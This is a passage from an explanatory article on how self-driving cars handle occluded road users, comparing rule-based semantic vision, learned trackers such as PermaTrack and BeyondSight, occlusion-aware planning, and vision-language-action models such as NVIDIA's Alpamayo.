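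$$v_x = \frac{738 - 631}{202 - 179} = \frac{107}{23} \approx 4.65 \qquad v_y = \frac{495 - 471}{202 - 179} = \frac{24}{23} \approx 1.04$$

Both speeds are in pixels per frame. The hidden car is moving to the right across the image, and slightly downwards.

The rule printed in the paper can't produce this result. It calculates the vertical position as `Y+MovX*T1`, which adds the *horizontal* speed times the elapsed frames to the old vertical position. That gives 471 + 107 = 578, which is 83 pixels too low. Using the vertical speed instead gives the published 495. The same error appears in the 2019 paper by Suchan and colleagues. The printed rule also uses two different names for what should be the same track, so it would not run in Clingo. Separately, the published prediction names track 2 as the hiding vehicle, although the explanation named track 3. The errors in the rule are evidently copying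 errors, and the working program must have had a correct version, but they are a little awkward for a method whose selling point is that people can read and check its rules.

The calculation also shows that the hidden car's own movement isn't enough to bring it into view. Its box is 40 pixels wide, so at frame 202 it would stretch from 738 to 778. The turning car's box stretched from 660 to 794 at frame 179, so if the turning car had not moved, it would still have hidden the other car at frame 202. The program therefore has to predict the movement of both vehicles, and an error in either prediction shifts the predicted time of reappearance.

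A final rule turns the prediction into a warning for the control system if the hidden road user should reappear within a set time and its expected position is in front of the self-driving car. At 30 frames a second, 23 frames gives the system only about three-quarters of a second's notice, which it would not have without the inference. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers roughly 11 metres in that time.

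Since the rules work in pixels, the estimated speed combines the other car's movement with the camera's. If the self-driving car brakes or turns while the other car is out of sight, the other car's true position in the image will drift from the prediction. The program is modular, and the paper mentions optical flow (estimating motion from how the image shifts) as one possible replacement for the Kalman filter's predictions.

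### From bump switches to traffic

The idea that perception is a kind of abduction predates the neural detectors that this program relies on. In the 1996 paper, Shanahan applied it to a small wheeled robot that sensed the world by bumping into things. Given a map of the obstacles and a record of the robot's movements, the theory predicts when its bump switches will trip. Abduction uses the same theory in reverse, starting from the switches that tripped to find obstacles whose positions and shapes would explain them. Shanahan summarized this as "prediction is deduction but explanation is abduction". He assumed perfect motors and sensors.

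Camera images are harder to interpret. In *A Logical Account of Perception Incorporating Feedback and Expectation*, Shanahan considered a humanoid robot looking at wooden blocks on a table. One block had two differently coloured halves, and one half was almost lost in shadow. Basic abduction tends to favour the wrong outline, because the border between the colours looks like an edge of the block. Shanahan's solution was to work out what else the robot should expect to see under each hypothesis, then make the edge detector more sensitive in just those places. In a small numerical example, one hypothesis starts at 0.54, slightly behind its rival at 0.58. After feedback, it rises to 0.80 and the rival drops to zero.

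Shanahan's *Perception as Abduction* (2005) combined these ideas into a single theory, the one Suchan and colleagues say they follow most directly. However, they left out the feedback from the logic program to the detector. The program may predict that a car will emerge near pixel 738 at frame 202, but the detector is no more sensitive there. Greater sensitivity in the right place could help it detect a cyclist whose front wheel is just showing past a van.

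Their front end is far better than Shanahan's. Shanahan noted that a single image contains too many features for a program to explain them all. A modern detector reduces the image to a few labelled boxes, which a solver can handle.

The group's first full version, described in *Visual Explanation by High-Level Abduction* (Suchan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2017; conference publication 2018), worked on recorded video. It ran an ordinary tracker over a whole clip, then used a logic program to explain and repair the result. The program had to supply a cause wherever a track started or stopped. An object could enter or leave only at the left or right border of the picture. If it vanished in the middle, either something had hidden it or the detector had failed.

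Many of the test clips came from feature films. In a scene from *The Bad Sleep Well*, the program joined several broken tracks and inferred that one person had passed behind another between frames 561 and 629. It also used rules about parts and wholes. For example, a face belongs to exactly one person and stays inside that person's bounding box.

That paper lists all its penalty weights: 1 for occlusion, 10 for a missed detection, 30 for entering or leaving, 500 for dismissing a track as noise, and 1,000 for having no explanation. For missed detections and noise, the program multiplies the weight by the number of frames, because occlusions tend to last longer than detector faults and a long gap should therefore count against a fault. This assumption is sensible, but somebody picked the numbers by hand.

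Several explanations can also tie for best. For a hotel corridor scene from *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, with two main characters and 11 tracks, the solver found 457 optimal explanations. Suchan and colleagues treat this as useful because a finer test could then choose among them, though in a moving car the program would have to pick one and proceed.

The number of hypotheses grows exponentially with the number of tracks, and the 2019 paper describes the offline method as unable to run in real time. The online program avoids this problem by solving one frame at a time and keeping its earlier conclusions fixed. The offline program can use the rest of the video to determine whether the car came back, but the online program has to decide at frame 235, and its algorithm only adds events to the list.

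### What the 2025 release changed

Suchan and colleagues (2025) turned the method into software that others can download and build on. It has an interface for the Python programming language and can connect to ROS, a widely used set of tools for linking the parts of a robot.

The framework is built around a reusable scene model, which stores every object's positions over time, its other attributes, and the events and fluents that the rules have produced. A developer sets up a scene, adds detections as they arrive, asks for predicted positions, and runs whatever rules the task needs. The scene model isn't specific to traffic. The paper also uses the framework to find symmetry in a photograph of elephants, and its opening example is somebody making a cup of tea.

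YOLOv11 replaces YOLOv3 as the detector in the printed code. Rules can now also call a neural network directly, for example to score how similar two objects look, and the solver can use that score like any other number. The printed example compares elephants, but the same comparison would clearly help with traffic. The 2021 program matches boxes by type and overlap alone, so it can't detect that a red car went behind the bus and a white one came out. A follow-up by Monsen, Suchan and Bhatt adds appearance to the tracking rules and learns their weights.

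The printed rule for reappearing is stricter as well. The program must already have inferred that this particular vehicle is hiding the object. The hiding vehicle must be visible, and the new detection must overlap it and lie close to the track's estimated position. These conditions would prevent an unrelated object on the far side of the road from being assigned track 13. But they could also prevent the program from matching the hidden car to its track if the detector finds the car only once it is well clear of the bus, because its box would no longer overlap the bus.

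The rule for hiding has become looser. It requires only that the boxes overlap and that the object isn't already hidden, regardless of which object is nearer to the camera. If the detector misses a cyclist who is riding *in front of* a bus, the rule as printed allows the program to conclude that the cyclist is behind it. A planner that relied on this conclusion might act as if the bus were shielding the cyclist from the car.

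### What the rules leave out

Suchan and colleagues call their treatment of uncertainty naive and say that it needs a proper probabilistic model. The program treats a detection with a confidence of 99 the same as one that barely passes the threshold. The Kalman filter estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, but the solver receives only the predicted box. After two seconds behind a van, a cyclist could be anywhere along several metres of road, yet the rules would still place them at a single point. The program then outputs one explanation, with no indication of how close the next best one came.

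There are ways to do better. Le-Phuoc, Eiter and Le-Tuan, in *A Scalable Reasoning and Learning Approach for Neural-Symbolic Stream Fusion* (2021), criticise the 2019 program because users have to know the right weights in advance, and because the solver starts from scratch on every frame. Their alternative keeps the logic but lets some of the rules be soft, meaning that an answer can break them at a price. The program learns the prices from labelled video. If $w(M)$ is the total weight of the soft rules that an answer $M$ breaks, its probability is

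$$P(M) = \frac{e^{-w(M)}}{\sum_{M'} e^{-w(M')}}$$

Suppose "the bus hid the car" breaks rules with a total weight of 1, "the detector missed the car" breaks rules with a total weight of 3, and there are no other answers. The probabilities are then about 0.88 and 0.12. A planner could use these probabilities, for example by slowing the car a little for an unlikely hazard and a lot for a likely one. Le-Phuoc and colleagues still have the program select the most probable answer.

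Trackers that don't use logic rules can also handle probability. *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (2025) describes one that uses probability distributions to work out how many objects there are and where they are, with a neural network refining the calculation. The tracker doesn't produce a readable event such as "went behind the bus". The 2025 framework's diagram includes Plingo, a probabilistic extension of Clingo, but none of the printed examples uses it.

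Better probabilities wouldn't help with events missing from the program's list. The solver can only select from the explanations it has, so it will label any other event as one of them. Someone who gets into a parked car disappears while their box overlaps the car's, which is also the pattern for hiding behind it. The program would report a hidden pedestrian and might keep predicting that they will step out. A cyclist who turns into a driveway behind a van would also stay listed as hidden, even after the van drives away and leaves an empty road, because under the printed rules only a new detection ends hiding. So the published program falls short of the consistent beliefs that its designers ask for.

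Adding an event is easier than retraining a network, because a programmer could write `enters_vehicle` with its conditions and effects and leave the other rules alone. But each new event is also another possible explanation, and the programmer has to set its penalty relative to those of all the others.

The rules also work only if the detector has found the road user at least once, because every event in the list refers to a track, and a track starts with a detection. If a child was already standing behind a parked van when the self-driving car turned into the street, the child has no track, and the program cannot reason about them. Suchan and colleagues include a pedestrian stepping out from between two parked cars among their sample safety-critical episodes, and they list "reduced visibility" as a separate dangerous situation. A careful human driver slows down beside a row of parked vans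 even without having seen anyone. To do the same, the program would need a rule that estimates how likely it is that someone is hidden there.

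## The case for learning perception from data

Advocates of learned perception expect that the semantic program will always be missing rules. Developers could add one for people hidden behind parked vans and another for people getting into cars, but other gaps would remain. Trained networks have gaps too, but developers can narrow them by adding examples and retraining, without first working out what the examples have in common.

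Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the industry used to build separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light turns green, which became unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models, which let "the data, rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. Vanhoucke's Waymo slides, *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, add that once the architecture is good, performance scales with model size and data. A hand-written rule doesn't improve with more driving data, though a program that learns its penalties from video, like the one by Le-Phuoc and colleagues, can.

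All this would matter less if networks couldn't learn the kind of knowledge that Suchan and colleagues write down. The hidden cyclist is a good test of whether networks can learn it.

### How a network learns that hidden objects persist

A detector that processes one frame at a time cannot tell that a car is hidden behind a bus, because the picture can be identical to one of a bus alone. The network needs a memory of earlier frames and training in which the right answer includes the hidden object.

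*Deep Tracking* (2016), an early attempt, supplied the memory with a recurrent network, which passes a set of numbers from each time step to the next. The paper called those numbers a "complete yet uninterpretable hidden state of the world", and critics dislike them because they are uninterpretable. Most trackers had no comparable memory. *Detecting Invisible People* (2020) found that the performance of leading detectors and trackers fell from 68.5% to 28.4% on occluded people.

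Tokmakov, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Track with Object Permanence*, combined memory and suitable training in a tracker called PermaTrack. For each frame, a network computes a feature map $F_t$, a grid of numbers that describes what is where. A gated recurrent unit then merges this map with the memory from the previous frame, $M_{t-1}$. In its standard form, the update is

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + u_t \odot \left(\tilde{M}_t - M_{t-1}\right)$$

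where $\tilde{M}_t$ is the proposed new content, computed from $F_t$ and the old memory. The gate $u_t$ lies between 0 and 1 at each point of the grid and sets how much of the proposal to accept ($\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry). This has the same shape as the Kalman filter's correction, with $u_t$ in place of the weight $K_t$. The difference is that the network learns from examples when to keep the gate nearly shut, for instance where a bus has just covered a car. Further layers turn the memory into object positions, box sizes and a score for whether each object is visible.

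Training the network was harder, because no large set of real traffic video had consistent labels for hidden objects. Tokmakov and colleagues used computer-generated street scenes, where every object's position is known. They first trained the network on the true positions of all hidden objects, but it scored slightly lower on their tracking measure than a network trained on visible objects alone (62.2 against 62.4), partly because the labels included cars that had not yet appeared on camera. When the team labelled hidden objects only after they had been visible for two frames, the minimum needed to estimate speed, the score rose to 65.9.

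The other problem was that people behave unpredictably while out of sight. In one scene, a woman walks behind a bus stop and then stands still. Tokmakov and colleagues therefore replaced the true positions of hidden objects with invented ones, in which each object keeps the speed and direction it had when it disappeared. With these invented positions, the network's score rose again, to 67.0.

That fiction is hand-written knowledge, nearly the same as the rule Suchan and colleagues use. They assume constant velocity in pixels, whereas PermaTrack's labels are based on constant velocity in three-dimensional space, which allows for the camera's own movement. (Labels based on pixels scored 65.7.) So PermaTrack learned permanence partly from a rule that engineers put into the labels. The network still added something, since the tracker it was built on scored only 61.2 when constant-velocity extrapolation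 was added afterwards, though some of PermaTrack's advantage came from better handling of partly visible objects.

Learning to track hidden objects also took a lot of data, and the ability was easily lost. With fewer than about 75 training videos, labels for hidden objects made almost no difference. When the team fine-tuned the network on real video whose labels stop wherever an object disappears, the network stopped tracking objects behind occlusions. The team had to mix synthetic and real video to prevent this. In 2022, Tokmakov and colleagues followed PermaTrack with a self-supervised version, which takes its training signal from the video itself.

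### Why driving networks dropped the cyclist

The same problem with labels also affects end-to-end driving. *BeyondSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that about 30% of road users in nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, are fully unobservable at any given moment. Standard practice is to remove the labels of objects that return no lidar points, so a network that correctly reports a hidden cyclist is penalized for a false alarm. Training has therefore rewarded networks for dropping hidden cyclists, even though the recordings show them disappearing and reappearing.

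Papais and colleagues put the missing labels back. Where an object disappeared and returned, they filled in the path between the two sightings, and where it left the sensors' view they extended its path for a short time. They then modified SparseDrive, an end-to-end network that keeps a numerical description of each road user. The new version, BeyondSight, updates its descriptions in these steps:

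- It predicts the current state of each known road user from the previous frame, without using the new image.
- It produces a second estimate using the new image.
- It keeps whichever estimate has the higher confidence and refines it.

They scored the result by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system finds more objects with fewer false alarms. With the original labels, every version scored 0 on hidden road users, even those with the extra memory. With the restored labels but no extra memory, SparseDrive scored 0.021. The full BeyondSight scored 0.249, compared with 0.421 for visible road users.

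Planning also improved, although the planner was unchanged. On 600 samples in which a hidden road user's future path came near the car's planned path, the collision rate fell by about half, from 0.163% to 0.08%. These tests compared planned paths with recorded traffic, so no car drove the paths and other road users could not react to it.

A score of 0.249 is still low. Papais and colleagues say that their network's estimates can become outdated during long occlusions, and that the restored labels may not capture hidden road users who suddenly stop or turn. If the cyclist brakes behind the turning car, BeyondSight will probably place them too far along the road, as the semantic program would.

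### What plain video teaches

A purer test of whether perception can be learned from data would use no labels, and Meta's V-JEPA comes close to this. During training, developers mask parts of ordinary videos. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers. Another, the predictor, uses these to estimate the numbers the encoder would produce for the masked parts.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They showed it pairs of clips that were identical except for one impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They measured surprise as the gap between what the model predicted and what happened, which should be larger for the impossible clip. On the IntPhys benchmark, V-JEPA picked out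 the impossible clip 98% of the time. Models trained on about 1,300 hours of video also scored highly, and even 128 hours gave results better than chance. V-JEPA had no built-in concept of an object, and Garrido and colleagues took its results as evidence against the idea that such core knowledge has to be hardwired.

This is about the strongest evidence the learned view could have, but the result has not held up well. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and longer occlusions. V-JEPA's successor, V-JEPA 2, scored 57.5% overall, compared with 50% for guessing and 96.4% for people. The models tested date from the first half of 2025, and later ones may do better. The low score is still worrying because the benchmark includes moving cameras, and a car's camera is nearly always moving.

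In October 2026, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked directly at what V-JEPA 2 predicts for the hidden region. They rendered a ball moving across a textured background, hid its path, and compared the prediction $\hat{z}$ with the encoder's description of two worlds, one in which the ball is still there and one in which it has gone:

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1 - \lVert \hat{z} - z_{\text{present}} \rVert_1}{\lVert z_{\text{present}} - z_{\text{absent}} \rVert_1}$$

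A positive $e$ means that the prediction is closer to the world with the ball. At the moment of occlusion, this was true in 92% of scenes for a version of the model that scores 84% on IntPhys. About a quarter of a second later, it was true in none. The average had moved only from +0.014 to −0.030, and a faint trace of the ball remained, but it was too weak to tip the comparison. (When Xie and Alanwar also masked 90% of the rest of the scene, as the original training did, this version kept the ball for 1.1 seconds. Two others still lost it almost at once.)

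After only 3,000 steps of further training on synthetic scenes of balls in boxes, the model predicted a ball in the box in 100% of scenes, up from at most 17%. But when later frames showed that the ball had gone, the retrained model still mostly predicted the ball for the earlier, hidden frames. Similarly, the semantic program keeps the cyclist on its list as hidden after the van has driven away.

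The retraining also raised the IntPhys score from 84.2% to 93.3%. However, a control version that never trained on hidden contents gained just as much, so a higher score on that benchmark doesn't show that a model keeps track of hidden objects. With another training recipe, the model kept a hidden ball moving for over a second but lost a stationary one. With a third, it kept the stationary ball but left a moving one where it was last visible. The experiments used balls and boxes, not traffic, and V-JEPA 2 is a general video model. Still, they suggest that networks can learn permanence but don't reliably do so without being trained for it.

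### End-to-end driving and world models in practice

When training an end-to-end system, developers can also compare its planned path with what a good driver did and adjust every part of the network to reduce the difference. If the driver waited for a cyclist who was out of sight, the network can match that behaviour consistently only by retaining some information about the cyclist, and engineers don't need to decide what to retain. But SparseDrive also learned perception and planning jointly, and it still scored 0 on hidden road users in the BeyondSight results. It may have kept traces of them that never reached its list of objects, as V-JEPA 2 did.

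According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing pure end-to-end networks. Waymo tried the same tools, but its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems don't meet the company's safety bar at its scale. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants everyone to adopt also favour a company with its head start.

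Nearly all of Waymo's design is learned. In 2025, Waymo described components that pass one another embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers, so that training can adjust the whole model together. The model also produces a compact description of objects, their attributes and the road layout, which engineers use to check the driving, run simulations and score the results. The full models are too big for a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour.

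A separate onboard layer then checks every path the driving model proposes. Waymo says this layer is also AI-based, but that it holds plans to "hard physics-based constraints and traffic laws". So although Waymo distrusts human priors in perception, it uses some to limit what the car may do.

"World model" is a loose term for a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop. Waymo uses one, the Waymo World Model, as a simulator. It is built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and generates matching camera and lidar data for events the fleet has never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant in the road (Waymo, 2026). Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different decision, for example to see whether the car could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. This is a version of the "what if" reasoning that Suchan and colleagues want, but engineers do it after the drive,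 whereas Suchan and colleagues want the car to do it on the road. Engineers can also choose where to put other road users, so they could simulate thousands of cyclists who are hidden from view but whose positions are recorded. PermaTrack's training required this kind of position data for hidden objects.

### Planning for people nobody has seen

None of these methods covers a child who was already behind the parked van when the car turned into the street, because PermaTrack, BeyondSight and the semantic program keep track of only objects they have detected at least once. Engineers usually handle this case in the planner, by assuming that somebody could come out of any area the sensors can't cover. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls such imagined road users "phantom vehicles" at intersections where the view is blocked.

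Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, give a precise version. Their planner keeps a set $H_t$ of all the states, such as positions and speeds, that a hidden road user could have. Slightly simplified, the update is

$$H_{t+\Delta t} = \mathcal{R}\left(H_t \cup S_t,\ \Delta t\right) \setminus \text{FoV}_{t+\Delta t}$$

$S_t$ contains the visible road users, and $\mathcal{R}$ gives every state anyone could reach in the next $\Delta t$ seconds within set limits on speed and acceleration. The planner then removes every state inside the car's current field of view, because anyone there would be visible. If the space behind a van was in view and empty a second ago, the only people who could be there now are those who could have reached it within that second.

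The car plans for the most likely future, in which nobody appears, but it may take a step only if it would still have a safe fallback, such as braking to a stop, whoever appears. Nyberg and colleagues simulate a car approaching the crest of a hill, where it can see only 15 metres ahead. Its hardest braking is 5 metres per second squared, after a delay of 0.2 seconds. To stop short of a stationary vehicle just out of sight, its speed $v$ must satisfy

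$$0.2\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5} \le 15$$

which gives about 11.3 metres per second, or 41 kilometres an hour. At its target speed of 15 metres per second, the car would need 25.5 metres. In the simulation, a planner that ignored occlusion couldn't stop in time. One with a safety filter added on top made an emergency stop whether or not there was anything behind the crest. The full method slowed down early and smoothly, and could stop if it had to.

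This fills the gap without logical abduction or training, but its knowledge is explicit and written by hand. Either camp can use it. However, Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car perfectly detects everything in its line of sight, and they guarantee safety only with respect to hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, which a child running out between parked vans may not do. If the planner allowed for every child who might run out, the car would have to drive very slowly down most residential streets.

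### The same cyclist in both systems

Semantic vision and learned perception both start from a neural network's detections, but they handle the cyclist behind the turning car differently. The table compares the semantic program's published rules with BeyondSight.

| | Suchan and colleagues | Papais and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it stores | A track, the event "went behind the car", and one predicted box | 256 learned numbers, a 3D box, a confidence score and a visibility score |
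| Where its knowledge comes from | Rules and penalties that people wrote, plus a constant-velocity filter | Labelled drives, with smooth motion filling the gaps |
| What changes its conclusion | A new detection that fits the track; an empty road isn't enough | Every frame, through learned layers that recompute the estimate |
| Questions it can answer | What is hiding the cyclist, since when, and where they should come out | Where the cyclist probably is and where they are heading |
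| How it fails | It gives an event missing from its list the wrong label | Its estimate drifts, or vanishes without a stated reason |

The main difference is that the semantic program receives only a type, a box and a score for each object from the detector, while BeyondSight works with the image features themselves. If only the cyclist's rear wheel is visible from behind the car, the detector's confidence may fall below the threshold, and the semantic program then receives nothing about the cyclist. BeyondSight can still use a faint sign of the wheel to adjust its estimate. The semantic program has the advantage of producing a searchable log of events.

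The visibility score in BeyondSight shows that developers can add readable outputs to a learned system if they have labels to train it on. They could presumably add "hidden by the turning car" too, but that output would be another prediction and might have had no part in keeping the cyclist on the list. The semantic program, by contrast, uses the inferred event to mark the cyclist as hidden.

### Rare situations

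Advocates of semantic vision can reply that a learned regularity is not guaranteed to hold outside the situations it was learned from. The semantic program's hiding rule applies to a carnival float as well as a bus, whereas a network may have seen ten million buses and no floats. V-JEPA 2 does well on a test of object permanence but loses track of a hidden ball in a fraction of a second. More data makes such failures rarer, but nobody can identify a part of the network that rules them out.

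However, the detector limits the rule's guarantee. The program can conclude that the float is hiding the cyclist only if it has a track for the float, which requires the detector to recognise the float as some kind of object. Otherwise, the program will attribute the cyclist's disappearance to a missed detection or to another vehicle whose box happens to overlap. The rule is general, but its inputs come from a network that, like any other, has trouble with rare objects. An end-to-end network that had learned to treat any large mass in front of a cyclist as an obstruction might cope better, since it wouldn't need to classify the float.

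Developers who use learned perception can also set firm limits without changing how perception works, by checking the planned path as Waymo and Nyberg and colleagues do. A car that always leaves room to stop for someone behind the float doesn't need to know where the cyclist went. But the check still depends on the car correctly perceiving what is in plain view, including the float. Neither camp can guarantee correct perception, so the evidence for it has to come from tests and from miles on the road.

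## The case for language models as the source of common sense

A driving dataset may contain no carnival floats, but people have photographed carnivals and written about them, including how crowds behave there. A model trained on vast amounts of text and images has probably learned some of this. Supporters of the third position hope to use this knowledge in cars, so that nobody has to write it down as rules.

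One of the best-documented attempts is Alpamayo, a family of vision-language-action models from the chip company NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) argues that end-to-end networks are still fragile in rare, dangerous situations, where they have few examples to imitate and little understanding of causes. Its model writes a short reason for the car's next move before planning a path.

### From images to words to a path

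Alpamayo-R1 treats driving as the completion of one long sequence:

$$[\text{images},\ \text{own motion},\ \text{reasoning},\ \text{path}]$$

The car supplies the images and a record of its own recent motion. The model then produces the reasoning and the path, basing each part on everything before it.

Language models work on tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, so images have to become tokens too. A vision encoder cuts an image of 448 by 280 pixels into patches 14 pixels square, which makes 32 × 20 = 640 patches. It then halves the grid in each direction, leaving 16 × 10 = 160 tokens. Each token is a list of numbers in the format the model uses for words. At that rate, seven cameras would produce 1,120 tokens for a single moment, and every token adds computing time. Some encoders use fewer tokens. One that NVIDIA tested needs only 8 per image, and the planned paths were no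 worse.

Next, the model generates its reasoning one token at a time, typically about 40 tokens. At a roadworks site, for example, the text described nudging to the right to avoid the construction barriers. NVIDIA calls this text a Chain of Causation.

A smaller network, the action expert, then plans the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the action expert can use what the matching layer of the language model computed for both the images and the written reasoning. The path consists of 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature (how tightly the car turns), and standard equations of motion convert these into positions. This rules out paths that no car could follow, such as a sideways jump.

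The action expert starts from random numbers and corrects them in a few steps, a method called flow matching. In training, it sees mixtures of a human driver's true controls $a$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and learns to estimate the direction from the noise to the truth, $a - \epsilon$. On the road, it repeats the update

$$a_{t+\delta} = a_t + \delta\, v(a_t, \text{images}, \text{own motion}, \text{reasoning})$$

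where $v$ is its estimate of that direction. Suppose one control value starts at 1 and should end at −2. The right direction is −3, so five steps of $\delta = 0.2$ each subtract 0.6 and arrive at −2. Different starting noise can lead to different paths, which is useful when a driver could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side.

### How training ties the words to the driving

Alpamayo-R1 starts from Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. The model first learns from recorded drives to output paths. It is then trained on 700,000 video clips with written reasons, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which it tries answers and receives scores for them.

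The written reasons required careful design. *Alpamayo-R1* describes earlier datasets as full of vague advice to be cautious, irrelevant remarks about sunny weather, and causes that the driver could not yet have seen. NVIDIA's team therefore drew up a fixed list of 15 driving decisions and defined each one. "Yield", for instance, means slowing for someone with priority, and is separate from following the vehicle ahead.

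An annotator watches two seconds of video and notes what matters in it, then watches the next six seconds and picks the decision the driver made. The annotator's written reason for that decision may cite only things from the first two seconds. Large models such as GPT-5 label most of the clips by a similar procedure, and about a tenth of the labels are human-verified. The smaller model trained on these labels therefore gets some of its common sense from a larger one.

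The reinforcement learning uses three kinds of reward. Another AI model grades the reasoning from 0 to 5 against a reference answer. A rule-based program translates the planned path into simple actions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", works out from the text what the model meant to do, and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The third reward favours smooth, collision-free paths close to the human driver's. NVIDIA added these rewards one after another:

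| Training | Path error | Reasoning grade | Reasoning matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus matching reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only good reasoning, the explanations earned much higher grades but matched the car's planned movements less often. The hand-written matching rule corrected this, though about one explanation in six still didn't match in the final version.

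### Does the reasoning improve the driving?

On a set of difficult recorded scenes, the best of six paths from Alpamayo-R1 was on average 0.868 metres from the path the human driver took. A version trained to output only paths averaged 0.994 metres, so reasoning cut the error by about 12%. But a version that named its manoeuvres without giving causes reached 0.928 metres, which is just over half the improvement. Some of the benefit may therefore come from committing to a decision before drawing the path, rather than from giving a reason for it.

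NVIDIA also let the models drive in AlpaSim, a simulator built from recorded drives, in 75 demanding scenarios. The share in which the car left the road fell from 17% to 11%. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference of about one scenario and well within the margin of error. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When NVIDIA left out the encounters that were another road user's fault, the distance barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. The model has also driven a test car through city streets without a human taking over, though the paper doesn't give the distance.

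Alpamayo 2 Super, from 2026, has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), roughly three times as many as Alpamayo 1.5, but NVIDIA's comparison of the two shows small gains. Path error on difficult scenes fell from 0.916 to 0.911 metres, and the AlpaSim score rose from 1.37 ± 0.10 to 1.50 ± 0.13. On NVIDIA's own benchmark of driving reasoning, the new model scored 0.433, up from 0.414, but OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 scored 0.502. That result supports the idea that broad training supplies the common sense, but counts against the idea that a driving model keeps all of it.

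The most direct challenge to this case is KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents a camera-based driving network with 68 million parameters and no language model, and reports that it beats both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. According to NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, those generations had about 10 billion parameters, so KE:SAI's network is roughly 150 times smaller. It trained in under a day on about 1,800 hours of public driving data, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo 1.

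Alpamayo-R1's improvement over its path-only version may therefore be due as much to that version's weakness as to the use of language. However, AlpaSim mainly tests whether a car stays on the road and keeps clear of others. A car can do well there without working out that a traffic light is broken or that a burning vehicle beside an open lane is dangerous. The third position is about cases like these, which count for little in a general driving score.

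### The delay

On a workstation graphics card, Alpamayo-R1 takes 99 milliseconds per decision and spends 70 of them writing the 40 tokens of reasoning. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in that time, compared with 0.4 metres in the 29 milliseconds a decision would take without the reasoning. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) also identifies reasoning as the main bottleneck, followed by path generation. The action expert generates the path in about 9 milliseconds, whereas writing it as tokens would have taken 222.

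One way to reduce the delay is to reason only when it seems worthwhile. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) introduced Alpamayo 2 Edge in November 2026, a 2-billion-parameter version for the computer inside the car. It skips the written reasoning during routine driving. NVIDIA then trained it in simulation, where its own steering and braking affected what happened next, and reports that this improved its driving there by 48.9%. An AI-generated summary on the same page gives the delay from image to path as 160 to 190 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels up to 2.6 metres. This delay is longer than the 100 milliseconds that the Alpamayo-R1 team called the typical limit for real-time driving.

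Skipping the reasoning in routine situations also creates a problem, because the model has to recognise that a situation is unusual before it starts reasoning. A street can look routine even when a cyclist has just disappeared behind a car.

Another answer is to keep the large model out of the car. NVIDIA proposes Alpamayo 2 Super as a teacher for smaller models, and some researchers go further and train a planner that contains no language model. Such a planner may learn good driving behavior from the large model, but it can't explain its decisions in words.

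A car can also run a slow model beside a fast one, as Waymo's robotaxis do with their vision-language model, so that routine braking doesn't have to wait for the slow model to generate text. Waymo has also researched EMMA, a single multimodal language model that interprets the scene and predicts the car's path. In 2025 a reasoning model called Poutine won Waymo's public challenge for camera-based driving. *Alpamayo-R1* cites this win as evidence that reasoning helps in rare cases.

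### Do the models look at the road?

A model with a lot of general knowledge can give a sensible answer about a street it hasn't seen. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, built a benchmark called DriveBench to find out how often this happens. They asked 12 models 20,498 questions about what road users were doing, what they would do next, and how the car should respond. The models were tested first with clear images, then with images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog, darkness or camera failure, and finally with black images.

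GPT-4o identified the movement of other road users correctly 59.0% of the time with clear images and 59.5% with black images. People scored 93.3% with clear images, and random guessing would give about 33%. On open-ended planning questions, which another AI model graded, GPT-4o scored 75.75 with images and 73.21 without. A model can guess which way a car is likely to be heading from the question alone, because the question names the camera and the object's position in its picture. Xie and colleagues had already rebalanced the source data, in which "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the self-driving car's own movement.

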